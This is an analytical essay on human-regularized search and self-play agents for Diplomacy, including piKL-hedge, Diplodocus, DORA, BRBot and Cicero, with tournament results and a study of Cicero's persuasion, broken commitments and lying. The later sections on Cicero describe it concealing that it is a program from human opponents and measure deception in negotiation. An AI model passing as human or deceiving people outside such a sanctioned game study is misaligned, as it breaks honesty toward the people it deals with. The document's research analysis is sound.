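The tree search used in chess and Go assumes that players take turns. In Diplomacy all seven players give their orders at once, so the value of an action depends on what the other six choose. Jacob and colleagues designed piKL-hedge for this. It builds on hedge, an older method for choosing repeatedly among options while favoring those that have done well, and adds a penalty for moving away from an anchor policy τ, here an imitation policy trained on human no-press games.

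On each turn, the program works as follows.

1. For each of the seven players, it samples up to 30 of the most likely actions from the imitation policy. Thirty actions each still allow about 22 billion combinations, so the program can't evaluate them all.
2. It draws one action for each player from that player's current policy over the candidates.
3. For every candidate a, it estimates the score that the player would have received by playing a against the six actions it drew for the others. A value network trained on human games supplies the estimate. The program keeps a running average of these scores, Q(a).
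4. It gives each player a new policy,

   π(a) = exp( (Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ) / Z

   where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and κ is a temperature that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done 512 rounds, then averages each player's policies over all of them. The program plays an action drawn from its own average.

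Once κ is small compared with λ, the formula in step 4 becomes τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, the same solution as in chess and Go. In Diplomacy, though, Q keeps changing as the other players' policies change. If a player's score varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.1, κ is about 0.0013 after 512 rounds. That is negligible next to a λ of 0.1 but larger than a λ of 0.001, so with the smaller λ the result still depends noticeably on when the search stops.

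The averaging in step 5 matters because the policies of single rounds can cycle, as when two rock-paper-scissors players each keep switching to whatever beats the other's last choice. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averaged policies approach an approximate equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues prove that a player could gain at most λ log(1/τ_min) by switching to another policy, where τ_min is the smallest probability the anchor gives to any action. They have no such guarantee for seven players.

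If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL-hedge reduces to the quantal response equilibrium, a standard model from economics. In that model people make mistakes, but a mistake becomes exponentially rarer as the expected reward it loses grows. A human anchor also accounts for habit, which makes some mistakes more common than others that lose just as much.

The method's list of candidates, value network and penalty all draw on human games. Setting λ to zero removes only the penalty, so the search without a penalty that Jacob and colleagues used for comparison still had far more human influence than DORA.

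### Close to the anchor is not the same as close to people

Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how far the averaged policy can end up from the anchor:

KL(average policy ‖ τ) ≤ (D + R/T) / λ

Here D is the range of possible rewards, T is the number of rounds, and R is the regret, which measures how much better the player could have done, penalties included, by sticking to a single policy throughout. R/T shrinks toward zero as the search continues, so the limit approaches D/λ. (The theorem as printed has the distance itself converging to D/λ, but the proof shows only that it ends up no larger.)

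The program could always have played the anchor policy and incurred no penalty. If it has done nearly as well as that on average, its average penalty can't be much more than the average extra reward it earned, which is at most D. The average penalty is λ times the average distance from the anchor, so the average distance is at most about D/λ. The same bound holds for the averaged policy, because its distance from the anchor is never more than the average of the distances.

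For Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, the guarantee is weak. At λ = 0.1 the limit on the distance from the anchor is 10 nats, which would allow a program to always play an action that the anchor gives a probability of one in 20,000. At λ = 0.001 the limit is 1,000 nats, which rules out nothing. The actual distance is usually much smaller, because the candidate actions on a single turn rarely differ in expected score by close to a full point. If they differ by at most 0.05, the limit at λ = 0.1 is 0.5 nats.

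Even a tight limit would restrict only the program's distance from the imitation policy, not its distance from people. Suppose the imitation policy gives 1% to an action that no person would play, and the value network wrongly rates that action 0.3 above the others. At λ = 0.1, the search raises the action's probability to about 17%. The program is then only 0.33 nats from the imitation policy, well within the limit of 3 nats that applies here, but KL(program ‖ people) is infinite because people never play that action.

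This could easily happen in practice, because the search picks out the actions whose value the network overestimates. The value network learned from positions that people reached, so it is least reliable about the results of actions that people avoid. Measuring how far a program's play is from people's requires comparing its choices with theirs.

### What the search did to accuracy and strength

Jacob and colleagues made that comparison on 226 no-press games held out from training. They counted how often each program's most probable order for a unit matched the human's. Matching a single order is easier than matching a whole action. A program that matched each order 60% of the time, independently, would get all the orders of a five-unit player right only 8% of the time. The percentages are therefore not comparable with those for chess moves.

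To measure strength, they had each program play 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy, where an equal player would score 14.3%.

- At λ = 0.1, the search matched human orders about as often as the imitation policy did and scored about 1.4 times as much, or roughly 20%.
- At λ = 0.001, it gave up some accuracy for a higher score. It still beat the search without a penalty on both measures, by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.
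- Agents trained by self-play predicted people badly. DORA matched 29.1% of orders. A related agent that started from human-trained networks, and afterwards updated only its value network, matched 37.8%.

A little search improved the prediction of human moves in chess and Go, but Jacob and colleagues found no clear improvement in Diplomacy at any λ. The average loss didn't clearly improve either, and at λ = 0.1 it equaled the imitation policy's.

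One likely reason is that the search looks only one turn ahead. In chess, 50 playouts can follow a line for several moves and find a threat that the network missed. In Diplomacy, the program considers what everyone might do this turn and relies on the value network to judge what follows, so the search adds little of the planning that strong players do. The test may also have been too small, since the gains in chess were between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points and 226 games might not reveal an improvement of that size.

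The higher the players' rating, the more accurately every search version predicted them, so search seems to capture something about how stronger players think. At λ = 0.1, however, the program was no more accurate than its anchor at any rating.

In Jacob and colleagues' mixed pool of agents, the imitation policy scored 7.9%, search with the penalty at λ = 0.001 scored 32.9%, and search without a penalty scored 31.3%. The gap between the two searches is only about one and a half times its standard error. Search therefore accounted for most of the added strength in this pool, and the penalty added little. But none of these opponents were people, and the search without a penalty still chose from human-like candidates. Training a program for a long time without a penalty is a harder test.

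### Diplodocus: predicting people without playing like them

Diplodocus combines DORA's self-play training with a search that penalizes departures from a policy trained to imitate humans. This anchor policy stays fixed throughout training, so it keeps pulling every player in the self-play games toward human habits. The value network therefore learns how positions turn out when strong but fairly human-like players continue from them.

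Bakhtin and colleagues made one important change to piKL-hedge. In each round of the search, every player draws a λ from a list instead of all players sharing one. During play the list is 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely. This represents a population in which some players mostly follow habit and others mostly pick what works, with no certainty about which kind the program is facing.

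The mixture matters most for mistakes. The table shows the probability the search assigns to another player choosing an order that loses 0.05 of a game's score, when the imitation policy gives that order a 10% probability and all the alternatives are equally good. The calculation leaves out κ.

| Model of the other players | Probability of the mistake |
|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 10% |
| λ = 0.1 | 6.3% |
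| λ = 0.01 | 0.07% |
| λ = 0.001 or 0.0001 | practically 0 |
| Diplodocus's mixture of all four | 1.6% |

The mixture falls between a program that gives the mistake a 10% chance, and so might gamble on it, and one that treats it as impossible, and so would never be ready to exploit it.

For its own orders, Diplodocus uses the lowest value, 0.0001. At that value, an advantage of one percentage point in expected score multiplies an action's odds by e^100, so the human anchor does little more than break ties. Diplodocus therefore comes close to playing the best reply to a group of players modeled as more human-like than itself, rather than copying a human player.

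The exception is the first turn, when the other players' values range from 0.01 to about 0.3 and Diplodocus uses 0.01 for itself. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to make its openings more varied and closer to human play.

### The imitation policy makes more mistakes than people

A simpler way to exploit human habits is to train a program to play the best reply to the imitation policy. Bakhtin and colleagues built such a program, BRBot, using training games in which one player maximized its score while the other six followed the imitation policy almost exactly.

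They argue that this approach fails because the imitation policy blunders more than people do, which would fit the weakness of imitators in chess. A program trained against it learns to rely on mistakes that real opponents seldom make. Its value network also misjudges positions that are safe only with accurate play. A stalemate line, for example, is a chain of units that no attacker can break as long as the defender gives the right orders every turn. If the imitation policy gives the wrong orders on 5% of turns, it will hold the line for ten turns only about 60% of the time, while an experienced player would almost always hold it. A value network trained on the imitation policy's games would then rate the defender's position far too low.

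Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how often the imitation policy and people blunder. Their evidence is indirect and comes from the lower scores of BRBot, which also had other disadvantages. They say BRBot may overfit to the imitation policy's particular weaknesses.

### How agents drift from human play during training

Bakhtin and colleagues tracked several agents through training and measured how well each one's policy network predicted orders in about 630 held-out human games. Without a penalty for departing from human play, DORA moved away from it as training went on, and so did DNVI, a version of DORA that starts from networks trained on human games. Both also did far worse than Diplodocus against six copies of a human-like search program. Diplodocus-High, which trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, improved its score against that program substantially while still predicting human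 orders accurately.

DNVI drifts away from human play because its training uses no human data after the first step. If its copies all happen to switch from the northern attack to the southern one, their results don't suffer, and later games don't push them back. A penalty for departing from human play discourages the switch each time, even when the southern attack would work equally well among copies.

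An earlier result fits this. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Paquette and colleagues had trained a network to imitate people, then continued training it with reinforcement learning. This further training made the network stronger in games with self-play agents but weaker in games with agents that imitate people.

The table orders the agents by how much human data they used. The pool scores come from games in which each of the seven players was drawn at random from the tested agent and eight baseline programs. In the tournament, the opponents were people.

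| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score in the pool | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26 ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27 ± 4% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks; proposals stay human-like during self-play | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Opponents follow the imitation policy | 18% | 23 ± 4% |
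| DNVI | Starting networks only | 15% | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13 ± 3% |

The programs' ranking in the pool roughly fits the idea that lasting contact with human play is what matters, but the pool favors Diplodocus. Five of the eight baseline programs used the same kind of penalized search, four of them with human-trained networks, so much of the pool probably played by conventions close to those Diplodocus had trained with.

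### The tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues then organized 200 no-press games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. Everyone was anonymous, and the players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. The organizers paid by the hour so that nobody had a reason to collude. Players had five minutes per turn, and each game ended at a random point.

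Diplodocus-High scored 27% on average, leaving an average of about 12% for each of its six human opponents. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo, a human ranked second and Diplodocus-Low ranked third. DORA scored 13%, slightly less than an equal share, and ranked 32nd.

The standard errors near the top range from three to nine points, so the order there is uncertain. The person ranked second averaged 25 ± 6% over 13 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or show that it is clearly better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error. A contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned, which would affect all four programs if the contractor assigned them evenly.

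The result supports the argument about conventions, but Diplodocus and DORA differ in other ways too. DORA's value network learned to evaluate positions in which everyone plays like DORA, so it would misjudge human games even if DORA's own orders followed human conventions.

### What three experts thought

Three expert players each studied 28 tournament games without knowing which program had played them. Each program had played seven of the games, one as each power on the map. All three experts picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about almost everything else. Experts 1 and 3 thought Diplodocus-Low was the strongest, calling it "exceptional" and "very strong". Expert 2 thought it was "very weak" because it left its own territory undefended to pursue doubtful attacks. The experts studied different games, so their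 disagreement may come partly from the games and partly from taste.

Two of the experts thought Diplodocus-High was the most human-like, and one of them called it boring. The third chose Diplodocus-Low, but said that some of its plays were stronger than those a person would choose. The experts saw no games played by humans under the same conditions, so their judgments only compare the four programs with one another.

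The experts' comments on cooperation are more informative. Expert 1 wrote that DORA's supporting orders were reasonable but that it misjudged what people were likely to do. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack, and the expert thought it failed to allow for players who want revenge. BRBot signaled friendship to every player at once, which the same expert considered no better than signaling to nobody. Diplodocus-High kept proposing alliances to players who were attacking it. An accuracy score would miss these habits because it is based on one order at a time.

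### Cicero: an anchor that depends on the conversation

In ordinary Diplomacy, players talk before each turn, and what they say changes what they are likely to do. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which plays this version. The data came from 125,261 games on the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included the players' messages, about 12.9 million in total.

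Cicero's anchor policies come from a network that predicts each player's orders from the state of the game and the messages so far, whereas Diplodocus's anchor depends only on the state of the game. Cicero's planning algorithm starts from these policies and uses a value network trained through penalized self-play to predict every player's actions and choose Cicero's. It runs again each time Cicero sends or receives a message.

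Each part of the method limits the other. Suppose Italy has promised to support Cicero's attack, and that 70% of people in such conversations keep the promise while 30% attack instead. If attacking would gain Italy 0.05 of a game's score, a search with λ = 0.1 raises the predicted chance of an attack from 30% to 41%. The promise still affects the prediction, but less when Italy has more to gain from breaking it.

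Cicero's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on the players' messages. A model that only imitated messages would have no plan, so Cicero's designers made it follow "intents", the orders that the sender and the recipient are most likely to give if the conversation stops there. They labeled every message in the training data with its likely intent. During a game, Cicero's own intent is what it currently plans to do, and the recipient's is whichever likely action would benefit Cicero most. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would be strategically harmful.

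Experts rated the unfiltered messages of three versions of the model in 126 situations:

| Model | Fits the state of the game | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| With the state of the game | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| With the state of the game and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Perplexity on people's actual messages improved by only 4% from top to bottom, while the share of high-quality messages rose by four fifths. As with chess moves, models that differ little in average prediction can behave very differently. An imitator that talks about units that aren't there will lose allies, even if most of its words are the ones a person would have used.

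Errors in messages can also build up, because the language model copies the style of its own earlier messages. One short or incoherent message makes the next more likely to be short or incoherent.

Cicero isn't designed to talk like an average player either. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give the model a player rating from 1 to 5 and always set it to 5, roughly the top 20% of players (*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). For opening messages, they also inserted examples written by Diplomacy experts. In a blind comparison, people preferred the messages produced this way in 73% of cases.

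Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero must have averaged more than 25%, about the same as Diplodocus did in a tournament without messages. The two tournaments had different players and game lengths, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

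Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing a program until afterwards. Brown and colleagues wanted to see how well Cicero could pass as a person, and they feared that players who knew would treat it differently. In their earlier no-press games, several players said they had tried to find the program to attack it, though they often couldn't tell it from the human players.

### How human Cicero's cooperation was

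Cicero's score doesn't show whether it won by negotiating or by giving better orders. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested this in 24 games with people they had told about the program. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places, 99 of the 168 in total.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the places, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally strong. With each of the seven powers, it also ended with more supply centers on average than people did. However, many of its neighbors were copies of itself, with the same model of how people behave, so it was the people whose habits differed from those of most players at the table. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the league games of how Cicero plays with six people.

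Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion by asking each person for their planned orders before negotiation began and reading Cicero's plans from its logs. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient's final orders included it and the original plan had not. A broken commitment was an order that a player promised but didn't give. The counts came from a program trained to extract promised orders from messages.

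| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People and Cicero both made suggestions in roughly 8% of their messages, but people's suggestions persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero's did. This may be partly because Cicero chooses to suggest actions that the recipient is already likely to take, and a suggestion that matches the recipient's plan can't count as persuasion. The players also knew that there were programs in the game and may have preferred to work with other people.

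Cicero also broke its commitments about half as often as people did. The counts are rough, since about half of the broken commitments that the detector flagged were false alarms, but Cicero's design should produce a difference in this direction because its messages follow its current plan. Its designers note that people in hostile situations seldom reveal their intentions. A faithful copy of human players would therefore lie more often than Cicero does.

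People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying more. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, though they were poor at spotting real lies. They also lied to it more. By their own account, they lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to people. (Wongkamjan and colleagues give 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent, although people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to one another.)

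Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked players to guess which opponents were Cicero. The average F-score, which combines how many of the guesses were right with how many of the Ciceros players found, rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. The researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. If the score is for identifying Cicero rather than humans, someone who labeled every opponent as Cicero would have scored between 0.77 and 0.81. The rise during the game suggests that players learned something, though it could also mean that they realized how many opponents were programs.

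In a separate test, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, four copies could not send messages, and the other three sent either their normal messages, only messages about orders, or random messages from old games. The better of the first two conditions added 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 supply centers. Sensible conversation therefore made almost no difference to copies that already predict one another well from the board. People might respond to it more, but all the games with people used the full version of Cicero, so they don't show how it would have done without its messages.
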